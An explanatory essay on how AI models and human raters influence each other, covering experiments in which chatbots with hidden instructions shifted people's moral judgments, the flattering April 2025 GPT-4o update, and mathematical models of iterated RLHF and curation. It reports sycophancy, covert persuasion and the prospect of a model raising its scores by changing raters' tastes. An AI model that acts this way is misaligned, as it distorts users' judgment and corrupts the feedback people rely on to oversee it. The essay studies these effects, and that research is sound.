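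Glickman and Sharot also tested a social judgment, using the image generator Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for photographs of financial managers, 85 percent of the results showed white men. Participants picked which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32 percent of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38 percent of the time afterward. A group that saw abstract patterns instead showed no such increase.

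The experiments stopped at the third step of the loop, without training a second classifier on the newly biased people, so they don't show that the bias would have kept growing. Glickman and Sharot also measured people only during or just after contact with the AI, and they leave open how long the bias lasts.

Warning people that an AI makes mistakes may reduce how much of its bias they adopt. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, participants classified patterns of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong recommendations for one type of pattern. In the first phase, people with the AI misclassified about a third of those patterns whether or not they had been warned, while people working alone misclassified 4 percent. In the second phase, the error rate was 24 percent for the AI group without a warning, 15 percent for the AI group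 with one, and 6 percent for the group that had worked alone.

### A chatbot instructed to change moral judgments

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) showed 53 young adults in Hong Kong eight short scenarios. In one, a judge takes a criminal case although he is friends with the defendant; in another, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. Participants rated how immoral each act was on a scale from 1 to 9, talked with a chatbot for five minutes, and rated the act again. About two weeks later, 47 of them rated all eight acts once more.

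For four of the scenarios, the chatbot had hidden instructions to change the participant's mind. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if below 5. For the other four, it chatted about something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats.

| Average immorality rating | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
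| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Unrelated chat | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The first row covers only the 26 people whose ratings were low enough to trigger the argument for strictness. Teng and colleagues say the effects grew over the two weeks, but the differences between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant, so the evidence supports persistence rather than growth. The chatbot had no consistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the acts.

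Part of the change could have happened without persuasion. Suppose a participant usually thinks the judge's conduct deserves a 6 but sometimes answers 7 or 5. If she happens to answer 7, the chatbot argues for leniency, but her next rating would probably have been lower anyway. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The unrelated chats are a weak check on it because high first ratings would tend to fall and low ones would tend to rise, offsetting each other in the average. Teng and colleagues report that supplementary analyses ruled this explanation out.

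When people are assigned at random to be persuaded in one direction or another, regression to the mean would affect both groups alike, so it couldn't explain a difference between them. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), whose title states its conclusion, used this design. In the study, 124 people judged a set of moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed 20 dilemmas with one of two models, assigned at random. One model favoured moral rules and duties, and the other favoured the best overall consequences. The researchers measured people's leanings again two weeks later.

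Teng's participants found the persuading chatbot as likable and convincing as the one that talked about pets. The researchers conclude that people did not notice the attempt to influence them. The evidence for this is indirect, since someone can notice an attempt at persuasion and still like the chatbot.

### A neutral thinking partner

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, studied something closer to ordinary use than a chatbot secretly instructed to make people stricter. They had 200 American adults write advice for strangers facing real dilemmas from Reddit posts. In each dilemma, a person's own interests conflicted with their ties to other people. One stranger, for example, had been offered a better-paid job in another city, but their partner liked the city where they lived.

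Each of the 200 participants gave advice on three dilemmas, the first and third without AI. For the second, 150 participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written passage that restated the dilemma's considerations. The models had instructions to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any value.

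After each piece of advice, participants completed part of a standard values questionnaire, rating from 1 to 6 how similar they were to various people described in it. The researchers calculated how much weight each participant gave to personal values, such as independence and achievement, compared with social values, such as caring for others and keeping to tradition.

After the second dilemma, people who had talked with a model gave more weight to personal values than people who had only read the passage. The difference was 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini, or between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations. Most of the difference came from greater emphasis on a person's own success and standing. Concern for others fell in relative terms but changed little in the raw scores.

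By the third dilemma, in the same half-hour session, the differences had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08 points, and none was statistically significant. The study was too small to reliably detect differences between the three models below about 0.37 points, so it would probably have missed a lasting shift of 0.1 points.

Participants moved in the same direction but did not detectably become more alike in which values they put first. Their advice did not become more similar either, although each person's advice contained words and ideas from their own conversation. By the third dilemma, however, participants who had used a model differed less from one another in how strongly they ranked some values above others.

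Rahman and colleagues connect the common direction with earlier findings that the outputs of commercial models reflect the values of Western, individualistic populations. The shift may instead have occurred because people thought for longer, since the conversations added nearly four minutes to the task. If the models are responsible, the direction of the shift matters more to developers than its size, because averaging over many raters won't remove a shift they have in common. Buying preference data from users of a competitor's chatbot wouldn't help much, because all three models produced nearly the same shift.

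### Why one effect lasted and the other faded

| | Teng and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's instructions | Change the person's judgment | Help the person think, recommend nothing |
| Participants | 53 young adults in Hong Kong | 200 adults in the United States |
| Compared with | Chats about unrelated topics | An AI-written passage on the same dilemma |
| Measure | How immoral a particular act is | Relative weight of general values |
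| Later test | The same acts, two weeks later | A new dilemma, minutes later |
| Later result | Shift remained | Shift had largely gone |

The experiments don't establish that deliberate persuasion lasts and neutral conversation doesn't, because they also differed in what they asked people later. Teng's participants saw the same judge and the same teacher again, so they could remember an argument about that case, or the rating they had ended up with. Rahman's participants faced a new dilemma, where points about a job offer were of little use. Someone could keep a changed opinion about one judge for years without becoming more lenient in general.

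Raters usually judge answers to unfamiliar questions, days or weeks after any particular conversation. Rahman's experiment included unfamiliar questions, and Teng's included a delay. A test closer to raters' work would combine these by having people discuss promises with a chatbot and, two weeks later, compare answers about a dilemma they had not discussed. It would also need a comparison group that spent the same time thinking about promises without a chatbot. Neither experiment had one, so we can't tell what the model contributed and what people would have worked out for themselves.

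### Writing with a model that has an opinion

A model can also influence people by finishing their sentences. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early experiment, in which 1,506 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The assistant was based on GPT-3, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT, and hidden instructions slanted its suggestions toward the view either that social media is good or that it is bad.

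People with an assistant were about twice as likely as those without one to argue its side in any given sentence, though they wrote most of their sentences themselves. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who had written alone. On this question, the favourable assistant had an effect of 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one had an effect of 0.19. Even among people whose opinion the assistant opposed, only 30 percent said its suggestions were unbalanced.

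The posts leaned toward the assistant's side from the first sentence. Jakesch and colleagues would have expected a gradual shift if good arguments had been persuading people. They suggest that writing a view down may itself have changed some opinions, because people without firm attitudes partly infer what they think from what they have done. A contractor who uses a model to draft comments on an answer could be affected in the same way, even if the contractor then picks the better answer without the model's help.

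A newer study by some of the same researchers found the effect on more serious questions, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. It involved more than 2,500 people in two experiments, according to the Science News article *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Those who saw a biased assistant's suggestions, including people who accepted none of them, ended almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale. A disclaimer that the AI could make mistakes didn't protect them. The warning about dark and light cells may have worked better because it concerned errors that people could see for themselves.

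### What a fading influence does to the loop

A single conversation with a model can move opinions considerably. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people tried to change strangers' opinions on British policy in text conversations that typically took 14 minutes. In the first experiment, the AI moved opinions by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale. Elite competitive debaters, with weeks of notice and cash prizes, moved them by 8.3. Both effects were measured straight after the conversations.

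The AI wrote far more than the debaters could, averaging 294 words per reply compared with their 54. When the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. This suggests that much of its advantage came from the amount of information it supplied.

If the effect of talking with a model fades between conversations, even a large effect may not change where the feedback loop ends. In the earlier calculation, raters start at 60 on a scale of strictness about promises, the model starts at 90, and both settle at 65. That calculation assumed that raters keep every shift. If they instead lose half of their accumulated shift before each new round, they move to 63 in the first round and then drift back to 61.5. After four rounds the raters are at 60.7 and the model is at 63, and both eventually settle at 60. The same happens, more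 slowly, if raters lose only a tenth of their shift each time. As long as raters drift back toward their original views and the model follows the raters, the model's starting point doesn't affect where they settle.

A model might not move all the way to its raters' views, however, because pretraining also shapes it. If it stayed at 90, the raters would settle at 65.5 just after each conversation and 62.7 by the time of the next. So even an influence that fades can keep people away from their own views for as long as they keep talking to the model. The preference data would then depend on when raters work, since someone who rates answers right after using a chatbot would be at 65.5 rather than 62.7.

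The views that raters return to after a conversation may also change. If even a small part of each shift is permanent, those views will gradually move toward the model's, and the outcome will again depend on the model's starting views. Teng's participants kept their changed ratings of particular acts for two weeks, but each of these experiments tested only a single session or a short series, so it is unknown whether the lasting shifts from many conversations add up.

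### Opinions made up on the spot

A passing influence can sway a rater more when the rater has no firm opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues connect preference data with sixty years of research on surveys and decisions. In a 1964 study of public opinion, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave nearly unrelated answers. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes, meaning that the person has no opinion but replies anyway, perhaps to be cooperative. When people construct a preference, by contrast, they weigh real considerations but base their judgment on whichever ones come to mind.

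Both kinds appear in data like that used for RLHF. In one exchange, a user says hello and the model offers to help. One rater scored this exchange three times, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100, and it is hard to see what opinion those scores could reflect. Another rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another, and may have been thinking of fairness the first time and evasiveness the second.

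In one dataset, the same rater's scores for two nearly identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points in 20 percent of pairs. In another, which asked raters how harmful various requests were, scores for similar requests differed by that much in 36 percent of pairs. One rater in the second dataset scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 for harm and a reworded version 0.

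A conversation with a chatbot can change a constructed preference without changing any belief. Suppose a rater knows four considerations about the promise to the brother, and three of them favour keeping it. If she decides by whichever comes to mind first, and each is equally likely to, she chooses the promise 75 percent of the time. If a chatbot then mentions two more considerations that favour the concert, she chooses the promise only half the time until she forgets them, although she still accepts everything she accepted before. Rahman and colleagues explain their result in much the same way, as a temporary change in which values were prominent while people formed a judgment.

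Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a choice someone makes 75 percent of the time can be a real, if weak, preference worth training on. But averaging over many raters won't remove all of the inconsistency, because some of it has a common direction. In the harm data, the less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, so treating them all alike made the requests look less harmful. Carelessness doesn't fully explain the inconsistency, which persisted among raters who passed attention checks. If chatbots bring similar considerations to many raters' minds, they would also shift those raters' judgments in a common direction.

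Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating some questions after a delay, or in different words, and giving less weight to answers that change. This would detect some temporary influence, since a rater who had just talked with a chatbot might answer differently at another time. But a rater whom a model had lastingly persuaded would give the same answer every time and in every wording, so repeating questions would miss that influence.

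## GPT-4o and users who reward flattery

Unlike paid raters, who judge advice meant for someone else, ChatGPT users who press the thumbs-up button judge advice about their own lives, and they may go on talking to the same model for months. If a developer trains on those ratings, the model learns from the approval of people it influences. OpenAI used such ratings to train an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users.

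### What changed in the update

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Users quickly complained of unearned praise. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that one user tested the model with a joke plan for a "soggy cereal cafe", and it answered that the idea "has potential". Their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

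OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The signals' relative weights affect how the model behaves. The April update combined changes involving user feedback, the model's memory of earlier chats, and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

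Some invented numbers show how this can happen. The sister from the earlier example asks whether she may skip her brother's move for a concert. A candid answer tells her to ask him first. A flattering one tells her that she always puts others first and deserves a night out. Her brother has as much at stake as she does, but only she can rate the answer. Suppose the candid answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.2 on the thumbs signal, while the flattering one scores 0.4 and 1.0. If the thumbs signal has 40 percent of the weight, the candid answer scores higher overall, at 0.68 to 0.64. At 50 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.70 to 0.60, so a modest change in the weights can reverse the advice.

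Users' approval had shaped GPT-4o before April. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, described thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a regular part of how the company teaches models to apply its written principles, and said that this time it had focused too much on short-term feedback. ChatGPT also showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and recorded which they preferred, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted by the blogger ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on such signals did not improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning, so users probably liked them for other reasons.

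It is uncertain how much of the flattery came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI wrote only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams who examined the update reached a firmer conclusion, that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Neither of OpenAI's accounts compares the update with and without those ratings.

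### Why the tests missed it

Before the release, OpenAI tested the update on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests it used to decide whether to release a model measured flattery, although the company's guidelines discouraged it. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and recording their ratings, choices and usage. These users liked the new version and, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, were more likely to come back daily.

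The A/B test could not show whether the training had gone wrong, because it measured much the same approval that the training had rewarded. A model trained to get thumbs-ups will tend to do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its advice has improved.

Employees noticed a problem when they talked with the model and compared it with their own idea of how it should behave. Some told the company that it felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the test users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

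Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI reduced the flattery by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day. It promised to test future models for sycophancy and to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B test results were good.

The restored version, from late March, also flattered people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries count it among the updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI kept it to avoid losing gains in mathematics, science and coding.

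The public complaints that led to the withdrawal were also user feedback, but they contradicted the A/B test results, possibly because the test recorded how people reacted to praise of themselves. Someone who enjoys hearing that their own idea is brilliant may still be put off when the model praises someone else's plan for a soggy cereal cafe.

### The campaign to bring GPT-4o back

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back more against delusional thinking. The older models disappeared from consumer accounts without a notice period (Willison, 2025). Users protested, including one who said in a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression, as quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Altman relented within days, and by 12 August all paying users could choose GPT-4o again.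 He said the company would watch usage to decide how long to keep it. He also hinted at a "warmer" personality for GPT-5, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

That October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It said that feedback from people who preferred the model's style and warmth had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimates that this could be about 100,000 people. The 0.1 percent seems to be a share of all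 ChatGPT users, though OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying users.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, but developers could still use it through the company's API. Some users had already begun training their own copies on its answers, so its habits could pass into models that OpenAI doesn't control.

The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that the campaign was still going in October. On 7 October, a supporter proposed that OpenAI publish the trained model without its training data or methods. A week later, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the remaining text versions on 14 January 2027, according to its list of retirements.

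### What flattery does to the person flattered

OpenAI's accounts describe what users approved of but don't measure how flattery affected their judgment. Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured both in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026). They first compared how often 11 models and how often people endorsed what someone had done or planned to do.

| Questions | People's endorsement rate | Models' average |
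|---|---|---|
| 3,027 general requests for advice | 39% | 48 points higher |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a signature | No human rate given | 47% |

In one case reported by The Decoder, someone hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was wrong. The top Reddit answer was that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park.

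Cheng and colleagues report that models endorsed the acts 49 percent more than people did. This is the average of 48, 51 and 47, so it seems to mean percentage points. The human rate on the Reddit posts is zero because the researchers kept only posts where the community had judged the author to be in the wrong. The rates also exclude answers that neither endorsed nor rejected the act, so a typical model's rate on the general requests is based on 885 of 3,027 answers.

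The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a quarrel, and read an answer that either endorsed or criticized their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot over eight turns.

On a seven-point scale, people who received endorsement rated themselves 1.5 to 2 points more in the right in the imagined quarrels, and 1 point more in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1 to 1.5 points in the imagined quarrels and half a point in the real ones. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 percent of those who had read criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read endorsement. The endorsing answers mentioned the other person less often,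 which may partly explain these differences.

These differences don't show how far flattery moved people from their original views, because the comparison group read criticism. The researchers had no neutral condition, partly because participants tended to take neutral answers as approval. Nobody knows who was at fault in the real quarrels, either. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say in their preprint that they deliberately asked about ambiguous situations, so some participants who became surer of themselves may have been right.

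### How flattery could change the next approval

Participants who received endorsing answers gave them quality ratings 9 to 15 percent higher than other participants gave critical answers. They also trusted the source more, and in two of the experiments they rated their likelihood of returning 13 percent higher. They often described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair".

This result is necessary for a feedback loop because the users who have just become surer they were right also supply the ratings and visits that train the next version. But a loop also requires flattery to change users' later approval. If their liking for flattery were fixed, the model would come to match it and then stop changing, as it did in the earlier calculation when the raters' views never changed.

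Flattery could change which users remain to give approval. Suppose that half of a chatbot's users prefer flattering answers and half prefer candid ones. The chatbot flatters everyone, and each month 90 percent of the first group and 70 percent of the second come back. After one month 56 percent of the remaining users prefer flattery, and after five months 78 percent do, even though no user's preference has changed. The users who tested the April update returned more often, but OpenAI has not said whether people who disliked the update left.

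Flattery could also change what a user approves of. Once the sister is sure that she deserves the concert, she may give a thumbs-down to a reminder about her brother that she would have accepted a week earlier. This is plausible because the experiments in the previous section found that conversations with chatbots can shift moral judgments. Cheng and colleagues didn't test it. Their participants rated the source they had just consulted, so the higher ratings may reflect a preference they already had.

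### Real benefits and overruled signals

People who wanted GPT-4o back may have been right about what helped them. The psychologist Stephanie Johnson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a friendly chatbot could help isolated or neurodivergent people practise social skills or keep track of their thoughts. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died, though we can't tell from such cases what is typical. They also report on research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, including a month-long study of 981 people in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but people who were already unhappy may have used the chatbot more.

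Users can also want a warm model without wanting one that endorses whatever they do. In one of their experiments, Cheng and colleagues varied tone and content separately, and a warm tone did not significantly change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. A developer could therefore give the campaigners much of what they asked for without distorting users' views of their quarrels. OpenAI has added warmth and style settings to its newer models, which fits this approach, but it has not said how often those models endorse users' conduct.

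A developer can overrule its users' approval, as OpenAI did when it withdrew a model that test users preferred, made GPT-5 less validating, and retired GPT-4o despite protests. It also pays contractors to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, as the leaked documents described earlier show. But several of these decisions followed other signals from users. OpenAI released the model that test users preferred despite a warning based on employees' own judgment, then withdrew it in April when users complained. After protests, it restored GPT-4o in August, and it cited low usage when it later retired the model.

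Regulators may give OpenAI a reason to limit flattery even when users like it. *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the attorneys general of 42 American states demanded the company's records on sycophancy and user retention.

The evidence for the loop is much stronger at some links than at others:

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Users approve of flattery | Observed in the experiments; users also preferred the flattering update in OpenAI's A/B test |
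| Training on approval makes a model flatter more | OpenAI's diagnosis of an update that changed several things at once |
| Flattery makes users surer of themselves | Observed after a single answer or conversation, in comparison with criticism |
| Those users then approve of more flattery | Inferred |
| Users' attachment to one model shapes later models | Reported by OpenAI, for style and warmth |

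*Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a published reply to Cheng and colleagues, describes their findings as a causal link between alignment strategies and human behaviour. In their experiments, however, Cheng and colleagues varied the answers people received and did not train any model on participants' ratings.

Researchers could test the inferred link by randomly assigning people to use a flattering or a candid chatbot for several weeks, then asking both groups to rate the same new answers. Some answers should be about strangers' quarrels, so that raters have nothing to defend. If the flattered group rated flattering answers higher than the other group did, even on these quarrels, flattery would have changed the standard users apply in the next round of feedback.

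## Users' choices and users' tastes that change together: a mathematical model

The experiments on flattery did not establish whether people changed by a chatbot later approve of different answers. If they do, the chatbot and its users each change in response to the other, and the outcome is hard to predict by intuition. Mathematical models can at least show what follows from given assumptions. The simplest ones hold people's tastes fixed, so they show how much of the outcome comes from selection alone.

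### Curation by people who never change

The image generator Midjourney answers a request with four pictures, and users ask for a larger version of the one they like. The public dataset JourneyDB contains only pictures that users enlarged, so a model trained on it learns from images that Midjourney made and users picked. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens if a developer repeatedly trains each new model only on users' picks from the last one. They assumed that users choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, extended from two candidates to any number.

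If users choose among very many candidates, one round changes the share of any output x as follows:

new share of x = old share of x × exp(r(x)) / (average of exp(r) over the old model's outputs)

Here r(x) is how much users like x. Suppose r is 0.6 for advice to keep a promise and 0.4 for advice to go to the concert. Each round then multiplies the odds that the model recommends keeping the promise by exp(0.2), or about 1.22. If the model starts by giving each piece of advice half the time, it recommends keeping the promise 55 percent of the time after one round, 88 percent after ten and 99.8 percent after thirty.

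Ferbach and colleagues proved that something similar happens in general. With K candidates per choice, each round raises the average of exp(r) by at least

((K − 1)/K) × (variance of exp(r)) / exp(highest r)

The gain is therefore guaranteed as long as users like some outputs more than others. In the long run, the model produces only the outputs users like best among those the first model could produce. Users' choices cause this loss of variety, though retraining on generated data can also reduce variety without any selection.

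The same proof shows that, with many candidates, t rounds of curation have the same effect as RLHF with a penalty of weight 1/t for departing from the original model. People who post their favourite outputs online can therefore train later models much as paid raters do, even without a reward model.

This loop partly passes the tracking test. If users had liked the concert better, advice to go to it would have won as long as the first model sometimes gave that advice, however rarely. But the result tracks only the order of users' tastes, not their strength.

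Curation can also favour things that users never meant to choose. Ferbach and colleagues ran the loop on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with an image classifier in place of users. When the classifier favoured airplanes, the model came to produce only airplanes. In another run, the classifier favoured the images it could classify most confidently, regardless of class. The proportions of the classes still became unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. If users prefer confident-sounding advice, curation might similarly favour whichever moral view is easiest to state without qualification.

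Mixing in real photographs stopped most of this drift. When curated images made up a third of the training data, the classes stayed roughly equal while the average reward still rose. The researchers also proved a limit on how far the model can move from its reference data, provided that curated outputs make up less than 1/K of the training data, where K is the number of candidates (less than a quarter for Midjourney's four).

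When models train on each other's outputs, more curation doesn't always bring a model closer to its users' tastes. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) kept tastes fixed but let two models train on their own and each other's outputs. Users' picks from one model then also changed the other, whose outputs were used to train the first. This could weaken the benefit of curation or even reverse it. With enough real data in every round, the two models still settled at a single stable point.

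### Retraining a reward model on the answers it rewarded

Developers collect preference data in rounds, so a language model writes answers that its next reward model learns from. It therefore influences its own future scores even if the raters never change. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) separates this influence from the ordinary effect of training.

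Let θ stand for the language model's parameters, φ for the reward model's, and J for the average score of the language model's answers, minus the usual penalty for moving too far from an earlier model. Since φ depends on answers that depend on θ, the full effect of a small change in θ has two parts:

dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) × (dφ/dθ)

The first part is the change in J while the reward model stays the same. The second, which Gauthier and colleagues call parameter steering, is the change in J that comes from altering the next reward model. Standard RLHF uses only the first part, so it pushes the language model toward answers that the current reward model overrates, even if retraining would soon lower their scores. The reward model can then end up learning mostly from these answers, and its errors grow stronger. Gauthier and colleagues call this "alignment collapse".

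The proposed remedy adds an estimate of the missing part to each answer's score. In the simplest version, the estimate is the change in that score between the last two reward models. Suppose retraining has lowered a flattering answer's score from 2.0 to 1.7 and raised a candid one's from 1.5 to 1.6. Standard training favours the flattering answer, 1.7 to 1.6. Adding the latest changes favours the candid answer, 1.7 to 1.4.

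Gauthier and colleagues first tested the idea in a simulation where they knew the best possible behaviour. Standard training approached that behaviour and then drifted away, while training with the correction reached it. They then trained a small Llama model for 500 rounds, using another Llama model in place of the raters, and had a third model, Qwen, compare the results on 817 questions that often draw false answers.

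| Correction used | Wins over standard RLHF | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With access to the simulated rater's preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Estimated from successive reward models | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The first correction used information that a developer wouldn't have when choosing between answers. The second needs only the reward models, but its advantage was small and nearly half of the comparisons were ties. These results suggest that steering matters, though they don't measure how much worse standard RLHF had made the model.

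Retraining can also correct a reward model's errors. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training in which a large, unchanging reward model stood in for the human raters. The small reward models trained on its choices agreed with it more each round, so the language model had fewer errors to exploit. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some exploitation remained after the fourth. Training on preference data from all rounds so far worked better than using only the newest.

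The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Gauthier and colleagues found collapse most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted, and in their Llama experiment they retrained only its final layer, whereas Wolf and colleagues retrained whole reward models. Wolf and colleagues also found that restarting the language model from its original version in each round was safest, since a model that had learned to exploit errors in one round was hard to correct in the next.

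In both cases, the stand-in for the raters never changed, so fresh judgments could always reveal an error. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a model's own answers make an unwanted bias look like something raters prefer. If the raters can change, foresight may even make matters worse, because a model that considers its effect on future scores could raise them by changing what raters like, as in Carroll's example of Bob and the conspiracy theories.

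### Letting tastes follow the outputs

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, added drifting tastes to the curation loop. Their October 2026 paper uses the following quantities:

- p_t(x) is the share of output x among everything the model produces in round t.
- f(x) is a list of numbers describing x, such as its topic or tone, scaled so that every list has length 1.
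- w_t is a list of users' tastes in round t, with one number for each feature.
- r_t(x) is how much users like x. To calculate it, multiply each taste by the matching feature and add up the results.
- τ is how sharply users distinguish between outputs they like more and less.
- η is the share of the training data that consists of curated outputs. The rest is reference data, whose mix p_ref never changes.
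- β is how far users' tastes move toward the model's outputs in each round.

Users see K candidates and pick candidate k with probability

exp(τ r_t(x_k)) / (sum of exp(τ r_t(x_j)) over all K candidates)

The developer then trains a new model, and users get used to what it produces:

p_{t+1}(x) = (1 − η) p_ref(x) + η p_t(x) H_t(x)

w_{t+1} = (1 − β) w_t + β m_{t+1}

Users' picks multiply the share of x by H_t(x). With very many candidates, this factor equals exp(τ r_t(x)) divided by the average of exp(τ r_t) over the model's outputs, as in the loop with fixed tastes. The term m_{t+1} is the average of the features in the new model's outputs.

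Suppose first that there is no reference data, so η is 1. A mixture of outputs that users like unequally can't last, because the better-liked ones gain share in every round. But if the model produces only advice to keep promises, users have nothing else to pick, and their tastes move toward that advice until they match it. After that, neither the model nor its users change. The same would happen if the model produced only advice to go to concerts, or any other single output, so every possible output has its own collapsed equilibrium, no matter how much users liked it at the start.

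Wei and colleagues proved that these states attract nearby ones. If one output is common enough and users' tastes are close enough to its features, its share approaches 100 percent, a result they call "winner lock-in". The proof applies only when the output already has a large lead. For example, if no two outputs have any features in common, it must have more than 87.5 percent of the total for the proof to apply. Outputs with identical features, such as two wordings of the same advice, are an exception. They can coexist indefinitely because users have no preference between them.

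### An example with two kinds of advice

An example with invented numbers shows that a smaller lead can be enough. The model advises users either to keep the promise, with features (1, 0), or to go to the concert, with features (0, 1). At first it gives each kind of advice half the time, and users start with tastes of (0.6, 0.4). In this example τ is 1 and β is 0.5, and there are many candidates and no reference data.

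In the first round, users' picks multiply the two shares in proportion to exp(0.6) ≈ 1.82 and exp(0.4) ≈ 1.49. The promise's new share is 1.82/(1.82 + 1.49) ≈ 0.55. Users' taste then moves halfway from 0.6 toward the new share, to 0.575.

| Round | Share of advice to keep the promise | Users' taste for it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.575 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
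| 4 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Users' taste for the promise weakens at first, because the model's advice is more evenly divided than their tastes are. As the promise comes to dominate the model's answers, users' tastes shift toward it too. If users start at (0.4, 0.6) instead, every number in the table applies to the concert, and the concert comes to dominate.

So far, the option that users preferred at the start has won, as it would if their tastes were fixed. The other option can win if the model favors it strongly enough at the start. Suppose users again start at (0.6, 0.4), but the model recommends keeping the promise only 30 percent of the time. With fixed tastes, keeping the promise would become the more common advice by the fifth round. With drifting tastes, users' taste for the promise drops below one half, to 0.47, after one round. The promise's share of the advice rises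 from 0.30 to 0.34, then falls to 0.33, 0.29 and 0.23, and the concert eventually wins.

The outcome depends on whether the users or the model change faster. If users' tastes moved only a twentieth of the way toward the outputs in each round, their original preference would have time to change the model, and the promise would win. When their tastes move a tenth of the way, the concert narrowly wins. In both cases, the users and the model end in full agreement.

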